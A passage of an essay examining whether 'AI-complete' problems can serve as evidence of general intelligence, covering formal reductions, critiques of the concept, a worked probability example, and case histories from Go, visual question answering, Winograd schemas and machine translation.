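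Yampolskiy added that this works only if questions may depend on earlier ones. Otherwise, he wrote, the problem is "readily solvable even by today's machines", such as Watson, the IBM program that had done well against human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* But a stand-alone question can contain the whole conversation so far and ask what a person would say next. If Watson couldn't answer a question like that, it hadn't solved stand-alone question answering. Restricting the problem to stand-alone questions therefore makes it easier only if the restriction also limits how long or complicated a question can be.

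For speech understanding, he used the reduction from Shahaf and Amir. Text-to-speech software reads a written question aloud, and the speech solver answers it. This works only if understanding speech includes answering the speaker's question, because a program that only transcribes speech would return the same written question.

These reductions are valid on a generous reading, but the problems are closely related. Each accepts any question that can be put into words, so reducing one to another takes little more than rephrasing or reformatting. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes, explains why narrower problems are different. Suppose a system translates difficult mathematics books perfectly and we grant that it understands the mathematics. We still can't ask it questions or get it to prove a theorem, because it only takes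 text in one language and outputs it in another. The notes sum this up as "interface matters", and their author doubts that any narrowly scoped problem is AI-complete. The trick with the French pronoun only partly gets around this limit on the interface.

Yampolskiy ended this part of the paper with a list of "strong candidates" that he had not proved AI-complete. The list mostly shows how freely people had been using the label, since it includes not only common-sense planning and machine translation but also dreaming, judging a Turing test, and managing changes to biomedical ontologies (formal vocabularies for medical data).

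### Programming and chess

Yampolskiy treats the problem of programming as turning a description in ordinary language into code that meets all its requirements, stated and unstated. For example, a student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that it shouldn't take an hour to move.

We can reduce the Turing test to this problem by asking for a program that responds to the judge's latest statement as an average human would, with the transcript attached if necessary. A good solution could be one line of code that prints "Not much, you?", because the difficult part is choosing the words. The request is only for an average human's reply, which is enough for the Turing test but not for step 2 of the proof.

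Yampolskiy concluded that programming is AI-hard but not AI-complete, because some programming tasks are beyond the human oracle. His example was "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which he said "is not known to be an AI-Problem". That example shows only that we don't know whether programming is AI-complete. If people write a program that passes, this counterexample disappears. A better example would have been a provably impossible task, such as writing a program that decides whether any given program will eventually stop.

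Chess is neither AI-complete nor AI-hard by his reasoning, because a standard board holds too little information to encode the questions in a Turing test. We can check this with arithmetic. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 237 bits. Ordinary text uses 8 bits per character, so a chess position can encode a question of about 30 characters, which is too few for "How do I get to the station from here?"

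The conclusion is surely right, but the reason depends on the size of the board rather than on what it takes to play well. On boards of any size, with no limit on the number of moves, deciding who wins at chess is complete for exponential time, which means that every yes-or-no problem a program can solve in exponential time reduces to it. If some exponential-time program could do everything people do with text, chess on boards of any size would be AI-hard by Yampolskiy's definition, which few people would want to say.

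### What does "polynomial time" add?

In the theory of NP-completeness, reductions must run in polynomial time. Without this limit, a program that converts independent-set problems into vertex-cover problems could itself find out whether a graph has an independent set of the required size, then give the vertex-cover solver a trivial graph with the same answer. The limit prevents this if NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, as most complexity theorists believe.

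Suppose that for every AI problem, some program solves it in polynomial time. Repeating a piece of text is an AI problem, because people can do it. A program can convert translation into this problem by translating the sentence into French and passing the result on to be repeated. The same method works for every other AI problem, so repeating text would be AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definition. Similarly, nearly every problem in NP would be NP-complete if they all had efficient solvers. Complexity theorists expect never to find such solvers, but the corresponding belief is much less attractive in AI, where researchers are trying to build efficient solvers for AI problems.

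We may not even need to suppose that human-level AI is possible. People can read only so much in a lifetime, so there are only finitely many questions a person could take in. A table with a good answer to each would be absurdly large, but a program that looked up answers in it would run in polynomial time, and the definition only requires that such a program exist. To avoid this result, we have to imagine humans who can handle questions of any length. Von Ahn and colleagues had recognized the underlying difficulty when they wrote that their AI problems don't involve asymptotics.

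The time limit also doesn't count the time the human takes. An oracle's answer normally counts as one step, even if it is a proof that took Wiles about seven years. Regan, in *Human-Computer Complementarity*, notes that Turing presented his ideas about machines and human thought "without regard to complexity or limits of computation".

We want to exclude conversion programs that do the thinking themselves. Text-to-speech software is acceptable because we already have it and know that it doesn't understand what it reads out. This is a reasonable but informal way to judge a proposed reduction, and it is roughly where the subject stood before anyone offered definitions.

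### The unrestricted test

The proof also requires an unlimited Turing test, in which the judge can ask any question of any length and, for some questions, wait years for the answer. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* quotes Turing's more modest prediction that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Five minutes is enough for perhaps a dozen exchanges, and contest programs have done well in short tests by steering the conversation away from questions they couldn't answer.

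Yampolskiy suggested that a complete test could in theory include one question from every problem the human oracle can solve. Even this test would be inconclusive, because one correct product doesn't show that a machine can multiply. Any test we can run is a proxy test, a finite stand-in for an open-ended ability. The proof, even once repaired, applies to the ability, so using it as evidence about a particular machine would also require an argument that passing the finite test shows the machine has that ability.

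### Good enough solutions

Šekrst restates Yampolskiy's proof without disputing it, but she writes that AI-complete problems still have no complete mathematical formalization. She allows that solving one would let us claim to have reached strong AI, or at least to have "crossed a significant barrier". In her view, a computational solution would certainly count as weak AI, meaning a system that simulates understanding, but whether it really understood would be "open to philosophical interpretations".

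Her doubt comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a system could follow instructions for manipulating Chinese characters well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker without understanding any Chinese. His point matters if human-level intelligence requires understanding. But the argument from AI-completeness is only about what a machine can do, so it doesn't depend on whether Searle was right.

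Šekrst also argues that reaching strong AI doesn't require exact solutions to AI-complete problems, since people don't solve hard problems exactly either. For example, people can find a short route through a set of cities without finding the shortest one. Similarly, deciding whether a certain three-node neural network can fit its training examples is NP-complete, yet researchers train far larger networks well enough to be useful. This is a good reason not to predict practical difficulty from formal hardness.

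But it also weakens the case for solution transfer, because a reduction that works for exact solutions can fail for approximate ones. In a graph made of 50 separate edges, with 100 points in all, the smallest cover uses one end of each edge and leaves an independent set of 50 points. An approximate solver that guarantees only that its covers are at most twice as large as necessary may return all 100 points. That cover is acceptable, but it leaves no points for the independent set, so it is useless for solving the second problem. Similarly, a machine whose replies are human enough to satisfy a judge might give answers that aren't good enough for medicine or mathematics, even if every question converted perfectly.

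### Later formal work

Proving a problem AI-complete is difficult partly because AI has no general theory of tasks. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) wrote that an aeronautical engineer can vary the wind speed and measure its effect on an airplane's stability, but that AI had no framework for varying tasks this methodically. Without one, it is hard to say what two tasks have in common, let alone prove that one contains the other.

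Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, formalizes the general intelligence side of the supposed equivalence. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. He argues that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution, and that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can be enough for a system to lose the property. The distribution D from von Ahn's definition therefore reappears, this time as part of the definition of general intelligence. If Majumdar is right, "equivalent to human-level intelligence" is incomplete until someone specifies which tasks count and how often each comes up. Yampolskiy's definitions don't specify the frequency of each task or how well a system has to do on it.

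## Is AI-completeness evidence or only a definition?

Suppose we call a lock "locksmith-only" if only a trained locksmith can open it, and then a stranger opens the lock on the garden shed. If the lock was locksmith-only, the stranger is a locksmith. That follows from the definition, so it tells us nothing about the stranger until we know whether the lock was in fact locksmith-only or could be opened with, say, a paper clip.

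"AI-complete" has the same problem if it means that only a generally intelligent system could solve C. "C is AI-complete and S solved it, so S is generally intelligent" is then true by definition, and the only doubt is whether C is AI-complete. In complexity theory a proof would settle that, but in AI nobody has such a proof, except for problems that already include all the others. Anyone who doubts that S is generally intelligent can therefore respond by doubting that C is AI-complete.

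### Two hard problems

KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a LessWrong discussion held soon after Bostrom's book came out, asked participants whether they thought common sense and natural language were AI-complete, and why. A commenter called devi found the notion "quite seductive". Devi wrote that borrowing the idea of a reduction makes it sound technical, but had never seen anyone explain how to get from a machine that understood language perfectly to one that could prove theorems or do philosophy. The usual argument devi had heard was that some problem is very hard and AI in general is also very hard, so they should be the same. Devi had not heard anyone add that if we could solve the hard problem, "this other thing would be really easy".

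Another participant, John_Maxwell, was keeping track of the weakest argument in each chapter. For this chapter he chose "taking the notion of ai completeness actually being a thing for granted". This was a little hard on Bostrom, who had reported the idea as something people often think. John_Maxwell gave no reasons for his choice, but devi's comment supplies a good one.

Complexity theory also shows that two problems can both be hard without being equivalent. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson notes that neither may reduce efficiently to the other. For example, nobody knows how to reduce the simulation of quantum computers to an NP-complete problem, or the other way round. As a hypothetical, he mentions that painting and writing poetry might be related to hard mathematical problems in this way. If some human abilities are like that, a solver for one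 would not help with another, and only the whole collection would be AI-complete.

How hard a problem is also depends on who is trying to solve it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticizes defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. People who define it this way include the word "complex" because some very simple organisms can find a path through a maze, and we wouldn't consider them more intelligent than us even if they did it faster. But a task that is complex for one solver may be simple for another, especially if one of them is a machine with very different hardware. Shipman's case for bestselling novels, in his answer to Chow, relied entirely on how hard they are for humans to write.

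devi thought that anyone on the site should be able to sketch the missing reduction, at least for an AI that understood language perfectly. It would probably involve teaching the AI in ordinary language, as we teach a child. This is close to Shapiro's idea of sending a learning system to school, and it assumes that the AI can learn from what it is told. Understanding may not be enough for that. Plenty of people can follow every sentence of a geometry lecture and still not be able to prove anything afterwards. devi suspected that the parts of such a sketch that didn't quite work might be the useful ones.

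According to devi, people may also be using one label for two kinds of problem: those that programmers probably won't solve before they build superintelligence, and those whose solutions somebody could fairly easily repurpose to build human-level AI. devi didn't expect perfect machine translation before AGI, but was much less convinced that anyone could turn a perfect translator into an AGI. If devi was right on both counts, perfect translation would show that AGI already existed, even though the translator had contributed nothing to it. But that inference would rest on a forecast about the order of discoveries, and devi warned that we could be very mistaken about what is hard.

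A participant called mvp9 gave an argument specific to language, that little human thought of interest takes place without it. But mvp9 also thought that translation programs might eventually match native speakers by finding patterns in a huge stock of translated text, without understanding any of it. mvp9 called "true" language understanding AI-complete, but only "in a rather trivial sense", because matching a competent speaker takes most of that speaker's other abilities. So translation is AI-complete if we define it to require true understanding, since the definition then includes those other abilities, but pattern-matching might be enough if any sufficiently good translation counts.

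### Taking solved problems off the list

Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, defined AI-complete problems as ones that only an AI with human-level intelligence can solve. He then remarked that the definition was subject to change, because machines could now outperform humans at tasks once considered AI-complete, such as image recognition, without being AGIs. By his own definition, though, image recognition had never been AI-complete, so the machines' success changed which problems people considered AI-complete and left the definition the same.

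He then suggested that exploring another star system, or building things there from local materials, might be AI-complete, in which case the probe would need an AGI. No outcome of the mission could refute that inference, because if a probe without an AGI did the building, it would follow that building wasn't AI-complete.

When a narrow system solves a problem on the list of AI-complete problems, it is right to take that problem off the list, as Chow did with tic-tac-toe. But whoever listed image recognition had reasons, perhaps that small children could do it and programs couldn't, or that it seemed to take a lot of background knowledge. Other problems are on the list for the same reasons, so a mistake about image recognition should make us less confident about them too.

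It is harder to say how much less confident we should be in the remaining labels. Suppose people have called 20 problems AI-complete and are right about ten of them. No machine can solve those ten until somebody builds a generally intelligent one, so until then every solved problem will be a mislabelled one, even though half the labels are correct. If narrow systems have solved five of the 20, at least five labels were wrong, but we can't estimate the total number of wrong labels from the fact that all five solved problems were mislabelled. As the number of solved problems approaches 20, the remaining labels become hard to defend.

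People can also take a problem off the list too quickly. Someone who argues "a machine did it, so it can't have required general intelligence" assumes that the machine isn't generally intelligent. If everyone reasoned this way, a machine with human-level intelligence could solve every problem on the list, and each success would count only as proof that the problem had been easy. Before taking C off the list, we need independent evidence that S is narrow, such as its failure at other tasks or knowledge of how it works.

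### General at what?

"General intelligence" has to be defined as well. Majumdar considers the common idea that an AGI is a system that can solve any problem. If we take "any" literally, no program qualifies, because no program can solve certain problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If we restrict the class of problems until some system can solve them all, in his view the restriction "carries all the substantive content", and calling the system universal only renames competence in a bounded domain.

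His theorem that generality depends on the choice of tasks has a short proof. Suppose a system does one task well and another badly, and the pass mark is set between its two scores. The system counts as general if all the weight is on the task it does well, but not if all the weight is on the other. But nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality, and the proof doesn't show that sensible selections of tasks would give different verdicts on any real system.

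His claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer general also needs qualifying. His definition allows a system to fail some fraction of the tasks, and the theorem covers only changes larger than that fraction. If the definition allows 5% failures and the system has been passing everything, it stops being general only if more than 5% of the weight moves onto tasks it fails. A smaller change is enough only if the system was already close to the limit.

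Anyone who calls a problem AI-complete therefore has to say which other tasks count. Once they have listed the tasks, whether a system that solves C can also do them is a factual question, not one settled by definition, as the phrase "all the substantive content" might suggest. So the argument is an objection to using the label without saying which tasks it covers, and it helps anyone who wants to test the label.

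### Buying skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can raise a system's performance on a fixed task as far as they like if they have unlimited training data or build in enough knowledge of the task by hand, so the score is little evidence of how well the system copes with anything new. He proposed measuring instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed.

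We already think about people this way. Suppose one person speaks good Portuguese after six weeks and another speaks it equally well after twenty years in Lisbon. They would get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, but we would expect the first to be better at learning Hungarian. On Chollet's view, "S solved C" is like the exam mark. To learn anything about general intelligence from it, we also need to know what it took for S to solve C.

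*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* makes a related point about intelligence tests. Vocabulary is a reasonable proxy for a child's intelligence because it tends to correlate with other abilities, at least among children who grew up with the language. A machine's vocabulary depends on what its designers put in. Its training data may also contain many tests like the one it is given, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate the abilities it would in a child.

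The same paper lists what people contribute when a language model solves a problem. They supply the training data, the architecture, the training task, the feedback and usually a carefully written prompt, and according to the paper, the machine contributes only the adjustment of its parameters. As an example, the paper cites a study that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of doctors and described the results as the model's "standalone performance", although people had spent significant time improving the prompt. That complaint is fair, but the list as a whole doesn't show that the model can't think, because the same reasoning would imply that a child can't think either. She contributes only some adjustments to her brain, while evolution, her parents and her teachers supply the rest.

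The paper's best example is an old puzzle. A 64-square checkerboard can be covered by 32 dominoes if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer might try all the arrangements and find that none works. A person might notice that both missing corners were red, which leaves 32 black squares and only 30 red ones. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Both methods give the same correct answer, and nobody could tell from the answer which one had produced it. But on a much bigger board the search would become hopeless, while the argument about colours would take no longer.

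### A table of every conversation

The bigger board suggests a reply to these objections, which is that success is stronger evidence when the system couldn't have achieved it by brute force. Aaronson describes an extreme case, a table that lists every possible history of a conversation between two people and what the second person would do next in each. He allows for conversations of up to 10²⁰ bits, which is generous because people often judge each other to be conscious within seconds. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass any Turing test up to that length.

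Few people would call such a program intelligent. So if we put no limit on resources, general intelligence isn't necessary for passing the Turing test, or for any other task with a finite number of possible inputs. On the strongest reading of "AI-complete", only a generally intelligent system could solve the problem, so none of these tasks qualifies.

But no one could build the table. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, and Aaronson cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. Leaving out the gibberish would shrink the table, but it would still be too large for longer texts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which implies about 10³⁰¹ plausible texts of 1,000 characters, less than a page.

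A program that holds a long conversation on a real computer must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Some of Searle's critics went further. They agreed that a giant table wouldn't understand anything, but argued that the only way to explain how a compact program held the same conversation was to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it. His own dispute was with the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Since a big enough table would pass the Turing test, anyone who thinks it impossible for a computer to pass has to argue from the resources it would need.

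The argument from AI-completeness requires less than the critics claimed, only that resource limits rule out some of the ways a narrow system could solve C. Other ways remain possible. A chess engine is compact but narrow, because its programmers found an efficient method that works only for chess. A table of answers is practical for a short, fixed test, since the answers to a thousand published exam questions would fit on a phone. So the limits support the argument most when the test is long and open-ended and the questions are new.

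A limit on the size of the finished program also doesn't account for what went into producing it, which was Chollet's concern. In a footnote, Aaronson cites a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. Anyone judging whether a system is general should therefore consider how much data and built-in knowledge went into it, as well as its size.

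### The label as a bet

None of this proves that any problem is AI-complete. McCarthy conceded this in the discussion that Chow began, and still called the notion worthwhile. He didn't say why, but one reason is that people can use and test claims they can't prove. Cryptographers, for example, rely on the difficulty of factoring, and are confident in it because many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed.

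On this view, calling C AI-complete means predicting that nobody will find a narrow shortcut to it. Because that prediction can turn out to be wrong, the label is more than a definition. Chow treated it in much this way when he wrote that tic-tac-toe is "demonstrably" not AI-complete.

The people making the bet have to settle its terms before anyone solves C, so that it doesn't turn back into a definition. For translation, they could use Shipman's panel of bilingual judges with unpublished texts. They might add that if a program passes, it should also be able to keep a small firm's accounts and plan a wedding after a week of instruction in plain English. If it can't, the label was wrong, and no one can later object that the panel was too lenient or that the translations lacked true understanding.

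A narrow program that solves C would refute the claim that C is AI-complete, but a generally intelligent system that solves C can't completely confirm it. Somebody may later find a way to solve C without general intelligence.

### What a success does to the probabilities

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* says that inferring a system's method from its success commits the fallacy of "affirming the consequent". Even if any general system would solve a task, a system that solves it isn't necessarily general. This is right as a point of deductive logic, but success can still be evidence that the system is general. The evidence is stronger the less likely a narrow system was to succeed.

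Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the test, we think there is a 10% chance that S is general. We also think there is a 50% chance that C is AI-complete, meaning that no narrow system can solve it, and we treat the two questions as independent. A general system solves C 90% of the time. A narrow one solves it 50% of the time if C is not AI-complete and never if it is. In 1,000 cases of this kind, we would expect the following:

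| Situation | Cases | Cases in which S solves C |
|---|---|---|
| S is general, C is AI-complete | 50 | 45 |
| S is general, C is not AI-complete | 50 | 45 |
| S is narrow, C is AI-complete | 450 | 0 |
| S is narrow, C is not AI-complete | 450 | 225 |

S solves C in 315 of the 1,000 cases. S is general in 90 of those 315, so a success raises the probability that S is general from 10% to about 29%. C is AI-complete in 45 of the 315, so a success also lowers the probability that C is AI-complete from 50% to about 14%.

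The label loses support because 225 of the 315 successes come from narrow systems working on a problem that wasn't AI-complete after all. We started out thinking that general systems were rare and that the label might well be wrong, so a wrong label is the more likely explanation for a success. Similarly, when the stranger opens the lock on the shed, we should think it somewhat more likely that he is a locksmith and much less likely that the lock was good.

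In the example, the label only lowers a narrow system's chance of solving C from 50% to 25%, because we give a 50% chance that narrow systems can't solve the problem at all. Someone who had never heard of AI-completeness, but who gave a narrow system a 25% chance for other reasons, would also arrive at 29%. So the label sums up an opinion about how likely narrow systems are to succeed, and is only as strong as the reasons for that opinion. It isn't separate evidence about S. If we were certain that C was AI-complete, a success would make us certain that S was general, even if we had started by giving that a chance of one in a million, and all of that certainty would come from the label.

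Suppose instead, with the other numbers unchanged, that the test is long and full of new questions, and S is too small to have memorized much, so that a narrow system solves C only 5% of the time when C is not AI-complete. We would then expect 22.5 successes from narrow systems instead of 225. After a success, the probability that S is general rises to 80%, while the probability that C was AI-complete falls only to 40%. Limits on resources matter so much to the argument because they make it a good one even for somebody who still thinks C is probably not AI-complete.

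Alternatively, we could keep the original numbers and give S a second, unrelated task, which general systems pass 90% of the time and narrow ones 5% of the time. If S passes that too, the probability that it is general rises from 29% to about 88%. The probability that C was AI-complete rises back to about 44%, but no number of further successes by S could take it above 50%, because once we are sure that S is general, its success on C is no evidence about whether a narrow system could solve C too.

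The probability that C is AI-complete would rise above 50% if narrow systems tried C and failed. With these numbers, one such failure raises it to 67%, and three independent failures raise it to 89%. But failures in the same field are rarely independent, because researchers working at the same time tend to try the same things. Most of the language programs that disappointed people in the 1980s relied on knowledge written in by hand, so a hundred of those failures may not provide much more evidence than one.

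## What happened when problems called AI-complete were solved?

In the example with invented numbers, S either solved C or it didn't. Real successes are harder to interpret, because people say that a machine has "solved" a problem in at least three situations. The machine may have passed a proxy test by a shortcut, without having much of the ability the test is meant to measure. It may be a narrow system that handles the problem only within tight limits set by the rules of a game or by the company that operates it. Or it may be a general-purpose system that solves the problem along with many others.

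### Go

In 2007, when programs still played Go badly, Shipman considered it the existing game most likely to be AI-complete. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by rules such as counting the pieces. This is harder in Go, where a player typically has about 250 moves to choose from, against about 35 in chess, and where counting the stones shows little about who is winning because they are all alike. Strong players judged a position by its shape and often couldn't explain the judgment, so it was reasonable to suspect that playing well required something programs lacked altogether.

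DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. One of its neural networks suggested plausible moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search program looked ahead mainly along the promising lines. DeepMind trained the first network on about 30 million positions from human games, improved it through self-play, and used self-play games to train the second. So a program with information only about Go could learn the judgment that players found hard to explain.

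A successor, AlphaZero (2017), needed no human games. It learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules and from playing itself, and beat a leading program at each. The same training method worked for all three games, but DeepMind had to train a new network from scratch for each one, and the network that played Go could not play chess.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) credit AlphaGo's combination of self-play and learning from wins and losses with a great influence on AI research, including later progress at Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate alliances. In 2024, DeepMind used a method based on AlphaZero to prove competition problems in mathematics, so Go doesn't fail Chow's test as plainly as tic-tac-toe does. But people first had to translate those problems into a formal language in which a program could check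 every proof. The system could then get an exact verdict on each of millions of attempts, as it could in Go, whereas no similar check exists for writing a novel or calming an angry customer.

Even at Go, programs turned out to have a weakness that no strong human player has. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats professionals. He slowly surrounded one of its large groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board. Researchers had found this strategy by training a program to look for weaknesses. Pelrine said that a human would spot the danger quite easily. A system can therefore perform as well as a human against ordinary opponents and still make worse mistakes than a human would.

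### Questions about photographs

By 2015 programs could write passable captions for photographs. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) argued in *VQA* that a rough idea of the scene and statistics about which words go together were enough to do this, which suggested that captioning "may not be as 'AI-complete' as desired". They proposed visual question answering instead, in which a program answers an ordinary English question about a photograph. Some questions are simple ("How many bikes are there?"), but others seem to take common sense, such as whether a pizza is vegetarian or whether a man is expecting company.

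"VQA: Visual Question Answering" (2015) used "AI-complete" loosely. It said that a compelling AI-complete task should require knowledge from more than one field, such as vision and language, and have a well-defined numerical score so that researchers can track progress. The second condition isn't about difficulty, and plenty of tasks meet both without being anywhere near equivalent to general intelligence.

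Agrawal and colleagues told online workers that they had built a smart robot that could recognize objects, places and facial expressions, and asked the workers to stump it with questions any human could answer by looking at the picture. They collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Ten other workers answered each question, and a program got full marks for an answer that at least three of them had given.

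People who saw the photograph scored 83.3%, while those who saw only the question scored 40.8%, which the researchers took as a sign that understanding the picture was critical. But a program that saw only the question scored 50.4%, well ahead of people who saw only the question. This comparison is rough because the people and the program answered slightly different portions of the test. The program also had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of answers from the same collection, where it learned which ones were common. Giving it the photograph as well raised its score to only 57.8%. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that this program did as well as a child of 4.74 years, based on workers' guesses about how old someone would have to be to answer each question.

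*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that programs were scoring points in visual question answering (VQA) by exploiting patterns in the questions and answers. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". The workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one. As a result, a program could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture, and score 87% on them.

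To fix this, they paired the photographs. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar pictures and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it must get one of them wrong. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for example when the question was about the colour of a banana and every banana pictured was yellow.

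| Training and test questions | Question only | Best program with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, original test | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original training, paired test | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Paired training, paired test | 43.0% | 59.1% |

Both programs lost six or seven points on the paired photographs, so both had been relying partly on habits of the question-writers. But the table shows that they also used the photographs. Access to the photograph raised scores by about 12 points on the original questions, and by about 16 after training and testing on the paired ones. The programs had some ability to interpret images, but less than their original scores suggested.

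Pairing reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reported that "2" was still the answer to 27% of the "How many" questions in the new training set. The paper said it remained hard to tell a program that understood pictures from one that exploited patterns in the questions. The paper still called the task "AI-complete", in quotation marks.

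Larger models later closed the gap. In 2022 PaLI, a Google model trained on images and text in over a hundred languages, scored 84.3% on the paired questions, about the level of human agreement on the original ones. PaLI could also write captions and read text in pictures, and today's general-purpose assistants routinely accept photographs. The narrow programs of 2015 and 2016 had earned much of their score through a shortcut, while later, much broader systems did well on a version of the test from which researchers had removed some of the shortcuts.

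### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The bottle would not fit in the bag because it was too small," "it" means the bag, but if "small" is changed to "big," "it" means the bottle. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In one version of that example, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence.

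The pairs were supposed to rule out shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right exactly half the time. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by matching words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is also too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. He expected that a machine would need common sense to solve the remaining sentences.

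Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge with Levesque, write that they had believed a machine with the knowledge to solve the schemas would know much more besides and would have a way of learning the rest. They were in effect making the argument from AI-completeness, since they thought that if someone solved the challenge, it would be possible to build machines for tasks that people had considered unique to human intelligence.

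In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems, where guessing would score roughly 50%. Most of the other programs contained hand-written knowledge for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November, compared with around 95% for people.

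Several researchers had predicted this. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had composed most of the schemas, that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy said the same year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he produced the 72.5% result.

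The paper concludes that the challenge was easy for humans and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. One reason is that some schemas broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, but people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. An earlier study found 37 such sentences among the 273 that researchers usually use.

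That flaw is too small to explain the final scores. A program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the other 236 would score about 57% on average, roughly the 2018 result. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the later climb to 90% on lenient scoring, subtler patterns in the sentences, and knowledge the models had picked up from huge training texts. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly.

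The leaked knowledge is an odd item on that list, since people also get much of their common sense from other people's words. It matters more whether a system can use that knowledge for other tasks. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the facts about what fits into what are the same for a trophy and a suitcase, a quart of milk and a bottle, or a robot loading a truck. A model trained on pronoun problems might be able to use those facts only to resolve pronouns. They also concede that such models would quite possibly solve schemas about subjects missing from the collection, which goes beyond memorizing a test. The models may therefore have had a real ability to resolve pronouns, and the mistake was to infer common sense from it.

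Their verdict mainly concerns models given extra training on this kind of problem, and they note that Elazar and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover models without it. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, scored 88.3% on the schemas with no such training. Its developers found that 132 of the schemas were in its training text, although its score fell by less than three points on the sentences their check had not flagged. By then, a high score was no longer informative about models with or without the extra training.

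### Translation

In 1960, Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to go inside a writing pen. The dictionary gives both meanings and the grammar allows both, so the translator has to know roughly how big these things are. Bar-Hillel maintained that no program anyone could then imagine would make the right choice. To handle every such sentence, a machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He recommended combining machines with human editors or accepting lower quality.

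There are two claims here. One is that good translation takes knowledge of the world, and the other is that nobody can give a machine enough of it. The second seemed safe as long as people had to write the knowledge in by hand, which was also what defeated the expert systems. It became much less safe when programs began to learn from text. (Bar-Hillel's own sentence is no longer any use as a test, because textbooks have printed it so often together with the answer.)

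Narrow systems got surprisingly far. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that neural networks built only for translation had matched professional translators on Chinese news stories. But the judges had rated sentences one at a time. The same year Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare whole articles, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Some mistakes, such as translating a name in two different ways, can't be seen in a single sentence. So the system had reached something like human level on isolated sentences, but the test didn't support the broader claim about translation.

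WMT, a conference on machine translation, runs the best-known annual comparison of translation systems. The subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) still described machine translation as "Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) called for an end to easy test sets. The 2025 comparison is the latest full one, since the next conference is scheduled for 28–29 October (WMT, 2026).

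To make the test hard, the 2025 organizers used recent texts that the systems were unlikely to have seen. For news, speech and social media, they kept the passages that another program had rated most difficult to translate. Systems received whole documents. For most languages, bilingual judges marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. The organizers used a statistical test to divide the systems into clusters. They also included translations by professional agencies but did not treat them as the right answer.

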